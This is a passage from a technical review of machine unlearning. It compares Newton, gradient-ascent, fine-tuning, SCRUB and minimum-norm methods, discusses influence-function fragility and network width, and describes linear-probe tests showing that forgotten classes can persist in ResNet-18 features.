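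The method may still work in practice, and it was tested by unlearning 1,000 random training images in three networks. The table gives accuracy on these images (the forget set) in per cent, reported as a micro F1-score, which is equal to accuracy for this task.

| Model | Three-layer MLP, handwritten digits | All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.3 | 88.0 | 94.5 |
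| Retrained | 97.2 | 82.7 | 93.1 |
| Damped Newton | 97.6 | 87.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 97.7 | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 97.8 | 79.6 | 92.1 |
| NegGrad+ | 97.4 | 80.7 | 91.0 |
| SCRUB | 98.1 | 90.7 | 94.1 |

On the MLP, the damped Newton update came within 0.4 points of retraining. But the original model was only 1.1 points away, and the Newton result varied by about one point between random seeds, so this test can hardly separate the methods. On All-CNN, the original model was 5.3 points from retraining, and the Newton update reduced that gap by 0.1 points. NegGrad+ came closest to retraining on the MLP and All-CNN and was furthest from it on ResNet-18. This difference may not be due to architecture, because each network was tested on a different dataset and the All-CNN score for NegGrad+ varied by almost nine points between seeds.

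Relearning tests give similar results. Zhang and colleagues counted how many epochs of training on the forget set it took to bring the loss on that set back down to a fixed threshold. The unlearned MLP needed 24 epochs and the retrained MLP 25, while the unlearned All-CNN needed 25 and the retrained All-CNN 17. An unlearned model that relearns more slowly than the retrained one also does not match it, although Zhang and colleagues count slow relearning as a sign of good forgetting.

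The damping explains much of this. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1 for the MLP, 200 for All-CNN and 2,000 for ResNet-18. When damping is much larger than the curvature, H_r hardly matters and the update is close to

θ_u ≈ θ_o − (1/λ) ∇L_r(θ_o)

which is ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 1/2,000 on ResNet-18. At a minimum of the full loss it is also a small step of gradient ascent on the forget set. The noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001 on each of 11 million weights, has a total length of about 3.3. The update could be that long only if the gradient had a length above 6,000, so the noise probably changed ResNet-18 far more than the unlearning step did. A method called "Newton" on an MLP and on ResNet-18 may therefore be doing quite different things to the two networks.

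### Near-singular curvature

Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* that the small eigenvalues that make heavy damping necessary are a normal result of training. Earlier research found that the curvature matrix of a trained network has many zero eigenvalues, and that its rank falls during training. In the two-weight model, the curvature matrix of the original loss, (ab − 1)², has eigenvalues 4 and 0 at a = b = 1. The zero arises because increasing one weight and decreasing the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged to first order. A network that can compute the same function in many ways has many such flat directions.

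The two standard repairs are the pseudoinverse and damping. The pseudoinverse ignores directions whose eigenvalue is exactly zero and inverts the rest, so an eigenvalue of 0.0001 multiplies that part of the gradient by 10,000. Damping of 0.001 limits the factor to about 1,000 in the flat directions, which may still be far too much.

Bui and colleagues measured the consequences on a small convolutional network with 20,728 weights, trained on pictures of clothing. A computer can store and invert the full curvature matrix of a network this small, so any errors can't come from approximating the inverse. They removed a random 80% of the training images. The model retrained on the remaining images reached 84.9% accuracy on the test set.

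| Method | Length of the update | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Newton with pseudoinverse | 3,709 | 9.5 |
| Newton with damping of 0.001 | 839 | 8.9 |
| Newton with cubic regularization | 0.36 | 85.2 |

With ten classes, 9% is no better than guessing. The successful version adds a cubic penalty to the quadratic approximation of the retain loss, (κ/3)‖s‖³ for a step s. Setting the derivative to zero gives

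s = −(H_r + κ‖s‖I)⁻¹ ∇L_r(θ_o)

so the damping equals κ‖s‖ and grows with the length of the step. A step of length 839 would bring so much damping with it that it could not be the solution. Since s appears on both sides, the method searches for the damping value at which the two sides agree. If κ is at least as large as the limit on how fast the curvature changes, the approximation never falls below the true retain loss, however far the step goes.

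The comparison is unduly harsh on ordinary damping because the table shows only the default value of 0.001. Zhang and colleagues used values up to two million times larger, and their networks kept their accuracy. Together, the two papers suggest that a Newton update can either destroy a network or leave it almost unchanged, depending on the damping constant, which has to be tuned for each architecture. Plain gradient ascent also did well in the random-removal test, with 84.7% accuracy on the forget set against 85.4% for retraining and 86.1% for the cubic method, so using curvature helped little there. Curvature helped more when removing a whole class. Test accuracy fell to 66% with gradient ascent, while the cubic method kept it at 79% and left only 1.4% accuracy on the deleted class.

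Inverting the full matrix took 6,355 seconds, about a hundred times as long as retraining. A faster version that uses random batches took 36 seconds. Bui and colleagues also ran this version on ResNet-18, deleting a CIFAR-10 class in five rounds. ResNet-18 still recognized 17% of the deleted class, compared with 0.5% for the small network. The target for both was zero. The ResNet-18 task also differed in that the network started from ImageNet weights and errors could build up over the five rounds.

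Another workaround is to calculate curvature only where the loss is convex. *IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) treats everything below the last layer as a fixed feature extractor and estimates each forget example's influence on the last layer alone, which keeps the curvature matrix small. It then uses these estimates to weight gradient ascent. But the published algorithm also updates only the last layer, so any trace of the forget set in the features remains, as it does with a linear head.

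### Do influence estimates predict retraining?

Influence functions use the same inverse curvature, so researchers who use them to explain predictions ran into these difficulties before most unlearning researchers did. An influence estimate predicts how the loss on one test example would change if the model had been trained without one training example. To check such estimates, researchers take many training examples, retrain the model without each one, and correlate the predicted changes in loss with the actual changes.

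Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, began with small feed-forward networks on the Iris dataset, where they could invert the curvature matrix exactly. With weight decay, the rank correlation between influence estimates and retraining results was 0.97. Without weight decay, the matrix was singular, so they had to add damping of 0.001, and the correlation dropped to 0.51. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Past about five layers, the estimated size of the weight change no longer matched the real one well, while the largest eigenvalue of the curvature matrix kept rising. High curvature alone does not invalidate the quadratic approximation, but it can occur alongside rapidly changing curvature, which makes the approximation inaccurate.

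The next experiments used image networks and the 40 training examples with the highest estimated influence on a chosen test image. The table gives rank correlations with the results of retraining.

| Network | Digits, test image with highest loss | Digits, test image with median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN (2,600 weights) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
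| LeNet (44,000 weights) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The values in the first and third columns fall steadily as the networks get larger, but the rest of the table is less regular. Removing weight decay raised the figure for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 0.42 to 0.69, but had the opposite effect on Iris. The choice of test image could matter as much as the choice of network. Basu and colleagues used the same weight decay for every architecture and suggest that each may need its own, so part of the decline with size could have occurred because that weight decay suited the larger networks less well.

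The ground truth is unreliable too. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, correlations were below 0.15. When Basu and colleagues trained the original ImageNet model for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one test image changed by 0.68, which could easily exceed the effect of removing a single image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, took up this last point and divided the mismatch into five parts:

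- The warm-start gap arises because an influence estimate describes a small move away from the trained weights, whereas retraining from scratch may end at a different minimum, as (2, 0.4) and (0.894, 0.894) are in the two-weight example.
- The proximity gap is the effect of damping, which holds the weights close to where they were.
- The non-convergence gap appears when training stopped early, so that the retrained model also differs because it had more time to improve.
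- Linearization error comes from replacing a curved path with a straight step.
- Solver error comes from inverting the curvature matrix only approximately.

Two of these parts, the proximity gap and the linearization error, can be roughly calculated for the model f = ab. With damping of 1, the best output under the distance penalty is 0.844 instead of 0.8, so the proximity gap is 0.044. A single step gives 0.857, so the linearization error is another 0.013. Bae and colleagues found the same order of importance in real networks. In MLPs, convolutional networks and small language models, the first three parts were the largest, and linearization and solver errors were usually at least ten times smaller. For logistic regression with weight decay, all five parts were small.

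Only the last two are errors in the usual sense. The first three mean that the estimate answers another question, which Bae and colleagues wrote down as an explicit objective, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a training set of N examples and a deleted example z, it is the θ that minimizes

(1/N) Σ D_i(θ, θ_o) − (1/N) ℓ(θ, z) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_o‖²

D_i measures how far the prediction on training example i has moved from the trained model's prediction, and ℓ(θ, z) is the loss on example z. With cross-entropy, minimizing the first term amounts to training with the trained model's predictions as labels. The PBRF thus raises the loss on z while otherwise keeping the model close to the trained one.

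To test this, they trained networks on a tenth of the handwritten-digit data, deleted 20 random examples one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with three candidate ground truths, again using rank correlation.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
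| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, a correlation of 0.4 in either direction can easily arise by chance, so the first column is consistent with no relationship. The relationship already disappears in an MLP with two hidden layers.

The two groups disagree on depth. Bae and colleagues found no strong link between the depth of an MLP and any of the five parts, while wider networks had less linearization error because they behave more like linear ones. Differences in procedure could explain some of the disagreement. Basu and colleagues started retraining from the trained weights and mostly tested the examples with the largest estimated influence. When they used examples from the 30th percentile instead, the correlation fell sharply even in the small CNN. Bae and colleagues deleted random examples, and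 most such deletions have small effects that are hard to distinguish from training noise. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) also re-examined the metrics and procedures behind the original verdict.

The PBRF works well for finding mislabelled or influential examples, but it is much less useful for unlearning. A model that matches the PBRF has a higher loss on the deleted example but otherwise keeps the original model's predictions, including whatever it learned from the forget set about other images. SCRUB has a similar objective, and its excessive error on forgotten images shows the risk. Bae and colleagues also deleted one example at a time, while unlearning requests often cover hundreds or thousands. In their MLP experiments, removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearization error and widened the warm-start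 gap.

Later research has largely accepted the new target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the PBRF for language models, along with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a curvature matrix with no negative eigenvalues. *Steering by Influence* (2026) does the same. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues chose a different target in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025). Because training is random, they ask how a deletion changes the distribution of trained models, and they show that influence functions emerge from this question without assuming convexity. This is closer to the formal definition of unlearning, which also compares distributions. They found that some examples change the distribution greatly without necessarily changing its mean, an effect that comparing average accuracies would miss.

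The most direct recent test is in *Under the Influence*, where Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type language models with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical pattern or fact. They then checked whether influence scores picked out those sentences. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. This suggests that when someone requests deletion, the influence of a piece of information can be spread over examples that nobody asked to remove.

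### One step of gradient ascent on a ReLU network

In one setting, a hidden layer provably does no damage. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, study a network with n hidden units, each of which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. Training adjusts only the hidden weights; the output weights keep their random initial values of ±1/√n. The two classes have labels y = ±1.

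The proof relies on a known fact about long training without weight decay. Once such a network classifies every example correctly with a low enough loss, its weights keep growing, but their direction approaches a stationary point of a different problem: find the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. At a stationary point of that problem,

θ = Σ c_i y_i ∇N(x_i, θ)

where N is the output of the network and the c_i are nonnegative numbers. The weights are then a sum with one term for each training example. The gradient of the loss on the deleted example points along that example's own term, so a single ascent step of the right length subtracts the term and leaves the rest.

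For a linear model, each term is a multiple of an example, so the subtraction leaves exactly the sum over the retained data. In the ReLU network, subtracting a term can switch a hidden unit on or off for some retained example, which changes that example's gradient and makes the sum inexact. Melamed and colleagues show that a tiny correction to the weights restores the original pattern of active units, so the unlearned weights point in almost the same direction as an approximate stationary point for the retained data. They extend the result to several deletions, each with its own step length, and prove that the unlearned network stays accurate on new data when the data come from two opposite Gaussian clusters.

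The theorem requires every pair of training examples to be almost orthogonal. For m examples of length close to 1 and a network with n hidden units, no inner product may exceed 0.01/(4mn). This assumption rules out the damage to similar examples that gradient ascent causes in linear regression. Real images are far from orthogonal. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, and by the Welch bound, some pairs of that many vectors must have an inner product above 0.01. The theorem's limit would be 0.00000005 even with a single hidden unit.

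Other assumptions are closer to practice but still often fail. Training must continue until the weights are near a stationary point and no example is misclassified, but most networks are trained with weight decay and many are stopped early. The step length depends on c_i, which ordinary training does not output. In an illustration with ten examples in 1,000 dimensions, steps much shorter or longer than the correct one left the network further from stationarity on the retained data. In practice, gradient ascent uses one step size for the whole forget set and usually takes many steps.

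The conclusion is also weaker than for a linear model, where the margin problem has a unique solution and the unlearning step provably lands close to the retrained solution. For a two-layer network, the problem can have many stationary points. The theorem places the unlearned weights near one of them, but retraining might not reach that one. Melamed and colleagues therefore describe their criterion as a necessary condition for successful unlearning, and they leave deeper networks to future work.

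## Network width: how spare capacity changes the result

Widening a network means adding units to its hidden layers or channels to its convolutions. This adds weights without changing the network's type, so varying the width can show how much of a method's success depends on capacity alone. A narrow network has to fit some training examples less well in order to fit others, but a wide enough network can fit them all. After some examples are deleted, the wide network still fits the rest, so many unlearning methods have no error on the remaining data to correct.

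### When the training error reaches zero

A model is underparameterized if it is too small to fit all its training data, and overparameterized if it can fit the data with capacity to spare. Comparing the number of weights with the number of examples is only a rough guide, so Alon and Dar use the training error instead. They call a network underparameterized if its training error is above 10% and overparameterized if it is below 0.1%. For 50,000 training images, these thresholds are 5,000 and 50 mistakes.

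Two training examples show why this matters for deletion. The retained input (1, 0) has target 1, and the deleted input (1, 1) has target 3. A linear model with one weight uses only the first number of each input, which is 1 for both, so with squared loss it predicts 2 for both. A model with two weights fits both targets exactly, with w = (1, 2). The table gives each model's prediction for the deleted input.

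| | One weight | Two weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning on the retained example | 1 | 3 |
| Newton update | 1 | 3 |
| Retrained from zero | 1 | 1 |

The one-weight model is wrong about the retained example, so the retain loss has a gradient of 2. Dividing this by the curvature, also 2, gives a step that moves the weight to the retrained value. The two-weight model already predicts the retained example perfectly, so its retain gradient is zero and no choice of step size or damping constant will move the weights. Retraining from zero ends at (1, 0), because the retained input has a zero in the second position and the second weight therefore never changes. Both (1, 2) and (1, 0) minimize the retain loss, but only (1, 0) is unaffected by the deleted example.

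Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, prove a general version of this. If the original model fits all its training data exactly, and an exact fit minimizes the loss, then the loss gradients vanish on both the retain set and the forget set, so gradient ascent cannot change the model either.

Cross-entropy weakens this result because it never quite reaches its minimum. The gradient with respect to the correct label's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. It is 0.4 when p is 0.6, but only 0.001 when p is 0.999. Gradient ascent on a forget example lowers p, so the gradient grows as ascent proceeds, whereas fine-tuning on the retained examples raises p and shrinks the gradient. The ascent step that Melamed and colleagues analyse depends on the small gradient that remains.

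Weight decay gives fine-tuning another way to forget. In the two-weight model, it shrinks the second weight by a constant factor at every step while the retained example holds the first weight near 1. With a common setting for image classifiers (a step size of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005), the factor is 0.99995, and the second weight takes about 13,900 steps to halve, or about 35 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images. Fine-tuning usually runs for only a few epochs, often with a smaller step size, so weight decay works too slowly to be much use.

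*Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) addresses the same failure by proving, in a simplified setting, that a fine-tuned model can perform perfectly on the retain set and still keep what it learned from the forget set. This does not necessarily contradict catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old skills when they train on a new task, because the new task in forgetting experiments usually conflicts with the old one, whereas the model already fits the retain set.

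Capacity also reduces catastrophic forgetting. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) proves for a linear model that the loss of performance on an old task becomes arbitrarily small when the ratio of weights to examples is large enough. This is useful when training one network on a series of tasks, but it is also a reason to expect fine-tuning to be less effective at erasing a photograph from a wider network.

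However, having many weights does not by itself make Newton updates useless. Two papers study models in which the number of weights is comparable to the number of examples. *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) found that one Newton step is not sufficient for certified removal for such models. *Gaussian certified unlearning in high dimensions* uses a definition of certification better suited to Gaussian noise and reaches the opposite conclusion, that one step followed by carefully scaled noise provides both privacy and accuracy. A Newton step needs a nonzero gradient, which is missing when a model fits the retain set exactly without regularization. Regularization can supply that gradient even in a model with many weights.

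### Spare directions

The directions that don't affect the retain loss can also make forgetting easier. In the one-weight model, any change to the prediction for the deleted input changes the prediction for the retained input by the same amount. In the two-weight model, the second weight affects only the deleted input. If a method updates that weight, it can change the prediction for the deleted input without changing the one for the retained input.

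An unlearning method can use the forget example to change the weights, but the example alone does not determine how far they should move. If the deleted input is given a random label of −1 and the two-weight model is trained on both examples, it fits the new label perfectly and ends at (1, −2), so it predicts −1 where the retrained model predicts 1. If the new label is instead 1, which is what the retrained model predicts, the same training ends at (1, 0) and matches retraining exactly. *MUSO* (Yang et al., 2025) proves that relabelling specific data can achieve exact unlearning in overparameterized linear models. For nonlinear networks, where the correct labels are unknown, its algorithm alternates between choosing labels and updating the network.

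NegGrad+ has the same weakness as random labels. Its retain term protects the first weight, but once its ascent term has any gradient to start from, that term keeps pushing the second weight down past zero. Extra width therefore protects the retained predictions but does not make the ascent stop.

### Alon and Dar's experiments on width

Alon and Dar tested whether real networks behave this way by training ResNet-18, the deeper ResNet-34 and their three-layer MLP at 13 or 21 widths each. Halving the channels in a ResNet-18 leaves about a quarter of the weights, because the size of a layer depends on the number of its inputs times the number of its outputs. The researchers used five unlearning methods to delete between 200 and 1,000 training examples, for a total of 64,656 runs.

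Most of those runs were for tuning. Alon and Dar chose each method's settings using a score, calculated on validation data, that increases with both accuracy on new images and success at the unlearning goal.

The experiments covered two unlearning goals, privacy and bias removal. For privacy, the forget examples should look like unseen images to the network, so a network with 95% test accuracy should misclassify about 10 of 200 forgotten images. For bias removal, the network should misclassify as many of the 200 as possible.

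Alon and Dar found that unlearning best balanced accuracy with the unlearning goal, either privacy or bias removal, on overparameterized networks. This held for privacy whether or not a method used the forget examples, but for bias removal only when the method used them, as NegGrad+ does. They report the results as curves over width, which differ between methods and goals, so there is no single figure for the benefit of a wider network.

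The vanishing retain gradient would explain the result for bias removal. A wide network that classifies the whole training set correctly gets almost no signal from further training on the retain set, and none that favours mistakes on the forget set. But the goal also puts retain-only methods at a disadvantage, because if the forget labels are correct, even a method that matched retraining perfectly would score badly on bias removal. Failure at this goal is therefore weaker evidence against a retain-only method than failure at privacy would be.

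Success at privacy is harder to reconcile with a vanishing gradient. One possible explanation is that privacy requires changing only a few predictions, and the random drift of further training, with settings tuned for privacy, may be enough to change them. Wide networks also tend to have higher test accuracy, which brings the target accuracy on the forget set closer to the original model's near-perfect accuracy. Part of the advantage of width may therefore come from a better starting model rather than better unlearning.

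### Changes to the decision regions

Alon and Dar also looked at decision regions, because error rates do not show where in the input space a network has changed. A decision region is the set of all inputs to which a classifier gives the same label. Unlearning moves the boundaries between regions, ideally only around the forgotten examples.

To measure this, they compared the labels that the original and unlearned networks give to inputs near the forgotten examples and elsewhere. One score measures how much the regions changed near those examples, and the other measures how little they changed elsewhere. Successful unlearning should score well on both. A method that leaves the network unchanged scores perfectly on the second but fails the first, and one that badly damages the network does the reverse.

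In overparameterized networks, successful methods could change the function in small regions and leave most of it as it was. In underparameterized networks, methods were less able to change one region without affecting the rest. Alon and Dar conclude that unlearning succeeds in wide networks because of this ability to make delicate local changes. The toy model is consistent with their conclusion, since its second weight controls this kind of local change, but the experiment shows only that locality and success occur together.

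Changing predictions only near the deleted images is more clearly right for bias removal than for privacy. If 200 random photographs are removed from a large dataset, the retrained network should differ little from the original, and the difference should be greatest near those photographs. But if the network learned something general from the forget set, as it would from a whole class, retraining would change predictions for a wide range of inputs. An update limited to inputs near the deleted images would leave that general knowledge in place.

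### Minimum-norm unlearning

Block and colleagues avoid the vanishing gradient in another way, without needing the forget examples. They define the correct unlearned model as the simplest of the models that fit the retain set exactly, according to a chosen measure of complexity. If that measure is the length of the weight vector, the correct model is the minimum-norm solution. In the two-weight example, this is (1, 0), because any nonzero second weight adds length without improving the fit.

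To find this solution, they use the gradient of the model's output in place of the gradient of its loss. For squared loss, the loss gradient is the output gradient multiplied by twice the prediction error. It vanishes when the error does, but the output gradient remains, and it shows which changes to the weights would disturb a retained prediction. The method therefore looks for a change Δ that solves

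minimize R(θ_o + Δ) + R̂(Δ), subject to Δ · ∇f(θ_o, x_i) = 0 for every retained x_i

where f is the model's output, R measures complexity and R̂ penalizes large changes. In the example, the output gradient for the retained input is (1, 0), so only the second weight may move. Minimizing the length of the weights then sets it to zero.

For a linear model, the constraint preserves the retained predictions exactly, so R̂ is unnecessary. With a hidden layer, the constraint preserves them only for small changes to the weights. In the earlier model f = ab, with a = 2 and b = 0.5, suppose a retained example requires an output of 1. The output gradient is (0.5, 2), so the weights may move along the line (2 + 4t, 0.5 − t). The shortest weight vector on that line is (0.235, 0.941), which gives an output of 0.22 instead of 1. The penalty R̂ keeps the change small enough to prevent this.

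The practical version, MinNorm-OG, uses squared length for both terms. The resulting update shrinks the part of θ_o orthogonal to the retained output gradients by a fraction 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty strength. Because these updates only approximately preserve the model's outputs on the retain set, MinNorm-OG alternates them with ordinary training on that set.

The theory covers linear models, linear networks (which have several layers but no nonlinear functions between them) and two-layer perceptrons, but not ResNet-18. The method finds the simplest solution exactly for linear models, whatever the measure of complexity, and for linear networks if R and R̂ are chosen suitably. For two-layer perceptrons, the guarantee is approximate.

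In a data poisoning test, Block and colleagues trained a small network on retained points from a sine curve and forget points that all had the same wrong value. After unlearning, they measured the largest distance between the network's output and the true curve. Another test used coloured and grey copies of images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, with a modified ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The network learned to name both the content and the colour of each image. The retain set contained only grey images, so a retrained network would describe everything as grey, and the unlearned network had to do the same while still recognizing the content. A third test used digits whose colour alone revealed the label in the retain set but not in the full data. A network that has really unlearned should rely on colour, the easier clue.

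MinNorm-OG outperformed baselines such as fine-tuning, gradient ascent and NegGrad+ across these experiments. The tasks suited it because, in each one, the retain set can be fit with a simpler rule than the full data. Removing a random tenth of CIFAR-10 leaves a problem about as complex as before, so a preference for simplicity should help much less there.

The minimum-norm solution may also differ from the retrained model. If retraining in the two-weight example starts at (0, 0.5) instead of zero, it ends at (1, 0.5) and predicts 1.5 for the deleted input, while the minimum-norm solution predicts 1. Deep networks start from random weights, and their training may not end at the shortest weight vector. The method might therefore change such a network even when the forget set is empty. A study that measures the gap to retraining would count that change as an error, even though it contains no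 information about any deleted example.

### How width can reorder the methods

Within one type of architecture, width most clearly changes the ranking between methods that use the forget examples and methods that rely on the retain loss alone. On a narrow network, the retain loss still has a gradient after a deletion, while ascent on the forget set is likely to damage other predictions. Widening the network weakens the methods that rely on the retain loss and makes those that use the forget examples safer. Alon and Dar found the resulting gap for bias removal but not for privacy, so the effect of width on the ranking can depend on the goal of unlearning. MinNorm-OG is an exception because it does not use the forget set but is designed for the networks on which fine-tuning stalls.

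These results don't support a general rule that larger models unlearn better. In language models, *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) found that gradient ascent on larger models suppressed the answers to targeted questions better but left more of the underlying biographical information intact. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tested models that process images and text. Of the Qwen3-VL models tested, the 8-billion-parameter one retained the least about the deleted people, but its accuracy on the people it was supposed to remember fell to 64%. The 4-billion-parameter one kept 94% accuracy but forgot much less. With LLaVA-1.5, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters left the main measure of forgetting unchanged at 42% and made two others worse. Larger language models are usually deeper as well as wider, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of width alone.

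Width also complicates any comparison between a linear head and ResNet-18. The head normally has too few parameters to fit 50,000 images exactly, but a full-width ResNet-18 can. If fine-tuning works on the head and stalls on the ResNet, the cause may be the ResNet's spare capacity rather than its convolutions or skip connections, and a wide enough MLP could stall too. A ResNet-18 too narrow to fit the training set exactly would be a useful control.

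## ResNet-18 trained end to end: forgetting in the output and forgetting in the features

A ResNet-18 trained end to end learns its features and its final linear layer from the same images, including those later requested for deletion. An unlearning method can stop the network from predicting a forgotten class by changing the features so that images of the class no longer stand apart from the rest. It can also change only the final layer, so that the class never gets the highest score. Forget accuracy falls to zero in both cases, but the second leaves the forget set's influence in the features. This cannot happen with a linear head on features learned from other data, because the forget set shaped only the head.

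### Hiding a class in the final layer

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a score of 8 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 1 for "truck". Each score includes a constant, called the bias of that class. Lowering the cat bias by 4 reduces the cat score to 4, so the network predicts "dog", although nothing in the earlier layers has changed. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, found that several unlearning methods greatly lower the bias of the forgotten class. When they lowered the "frog" bias by hand in a five-layer convolutional network, a shift of 5.5 cut accuracy on frogs to 19% and left accuracy on the other CIFAR-10 classes at about 90%.

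They also tested logit masking, which sets the forgotten class's score to minus infinity at inference and changes no weights. On ResNet-18 with one CIFAR-10 class removed, masking gave 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and 86.8% on the others, compared with 0% and 86.0% for retraining. A network that had forgotten nothing therefore matched the retrained one on the forgotten class and scored slightly higher on the others.

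Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that networks with identical scores can have different features. The final layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 turns 512 features into ten scores, so at least 502 independent directions in feature space have no effect on any score. Adding a fixed vector along one of these directions to a retrained network's features for every forgotten image leaves all the scores unchanged, but another linear classifier could detect the shift.

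*An Illusion of Unlearning?* explains why changing the final layer can so easily hide a class. When a classifier trains until its training error is close to zero, it tends toward a pattern called neural collapse. The features of each class cluster around their mean, the class means spread out at equal angles, and the final layer's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean. The NegGrad objective raises the loss on the forget set. If the class means stay fixed during unlearning, the best final layer for this objective gives the forgotten class k the weight vector −(1 − γ)μ_k, where μ_k is the class mean and γ is between 0 and 1. This vector points directly away from the mean it used to line up with. Because the proof assumes fixed features, it shows that changing the final layer is enough to hide a class, but real methods may change the features too.

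Experiments with ResNet-18 confirmed that changing only the final layer is enough to make the network forget a class in its output. Seven methods, each restricted to that layer, reduced accuracy on the deleted CIFAR-10 class to 0.01% or less and kept accuracy on the other classes between 93.1% and 94.5%, compared with 94.7% for retraining. Fine-tuning left 48% accuracy on the deleted class when applied to the whole network, but none when applied only to the final layer. This is probably because no retained image has the deleted label, so every training step lowers that label's score, and with the features frozen, only the final layer can change to lower it.

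### The probe test

A linear probe can reveal a class that the final layer has hidden. The test has five steps:

1. Unlearn the class, then freeze the network and discard its final layer.
2. Pass all the training images through the frozen layers, including the forgotten ones, and record the 512 features of each image.
3. Train a new linear classifier on these features with the original labels, so that the forgotten class gets its label back.
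4. Measure the new classifier's accuracy on the forgotten class and on the retained classes.
5. Do the same with a retrained network.

The third step supplies the labels that the network was supposed to forget. A high score therefore means only that images of the class are easy to separate from the others, which may also be true in a network that never trained on them. For example, features learned from birds, ships and trucks help to recognize airplanes. Only the amount by which the score exceeds the retrained network's score is evidence that the network retains information from the forget set.

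A simpler version needs no training. It averages the features of each class and assigns every image to the class with the nearest average.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* applied both tests to ResNet-18 after removing one class of CIFAR-10. Two of the methods it tested have not yet been described in this report. SVD projects out feature directions associated with the forget set. UNSIR trains on noise designed to damage the network's accuracy on the forgotten class, then repairs the network with retained images. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class in per cent, with the difference from retraining in brackets.

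| Model | Output | Linear probe | Nearest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 (+16.7) | 94.0 (+46.9) |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 77.4 | 47.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.7 | 89.7 (+12.4) | 89.6 (+42.6) |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 (−10.3) | 52.0 (+4.9) |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 (−2.6) | 55.3 (+8.2) |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 (+15.1) | 80.3 (+33.2) |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 (+15.2) | 93.7 (+46.6) |
| SVD | 0.0 | 61.8 (−15.6) | 34.5 (−12.5) |
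| UNSIR | 0.5 | 85.3 (+7.9) | 62.7 (+15.7) |

After NegGrad+, accuracy on the forgotten class was 0% at the output and 67% under the probe. The retrained network reached 77% under the probe, so the class was harder to recover from NegGrad+ than from a network that had never trained on it. Random labels and SalUn, by contrast, clearly failed, since their probe accuracy was within two points of the original network's. During random-label unlearning, forget accuracy at the output dropped to almost zero within the first few iterations, while probe accuracy stayed high.

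NegGrad+ and SCRUB were below retraining on one of the two tests and above it on the other, so neither result is strong evidence about whether these methods left a residue. The results also depend on the dataset. When one CIFAR-100 class was removed, the probe reached 85% on the retrained network and 75% on the original, and every unlearned network fell below the retrained one. When ten classes were removed, random labels and SalUn were again 11 or 12 points above the retrained network, and NegGrad+ was about one point above it.

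*An Illusion of Unlearning?* proposes fixing each weight vector in the final layer to the mean feature vector of its class, so that a method cannot hide the deleted class by changing the direction of one vector. With this change, UNSIR's probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85% to 31%. The paper counts this as an improvement on retraining, but if the goal is to match the retrained network, 31% is 46 points too low. A network unlearned using random labels with the same constraint still recognized 81% of the deleted class at the output.

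### A lower baseline, and a disagreement between feature measures

Yong and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on ResNet-18 after removing airplanes from CIFAR-10. Their retrained network reached 45.1%, far below the 77% in the other study. The probe may explain part of this difference, because they trained it for ten epochs with a small step size of 0.001. That may be too little training for a class that the features separate only weakly. They also started their networks from CIFAR-100 weights.

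SCRUB's probe accuracy was 75% in the first study and 46% in the second, but in both it was within three points of the retrained network's. Most of the difference between the two percentages comes from the baselines, so it isn't evidence that SCRUB erased much more in the second study.

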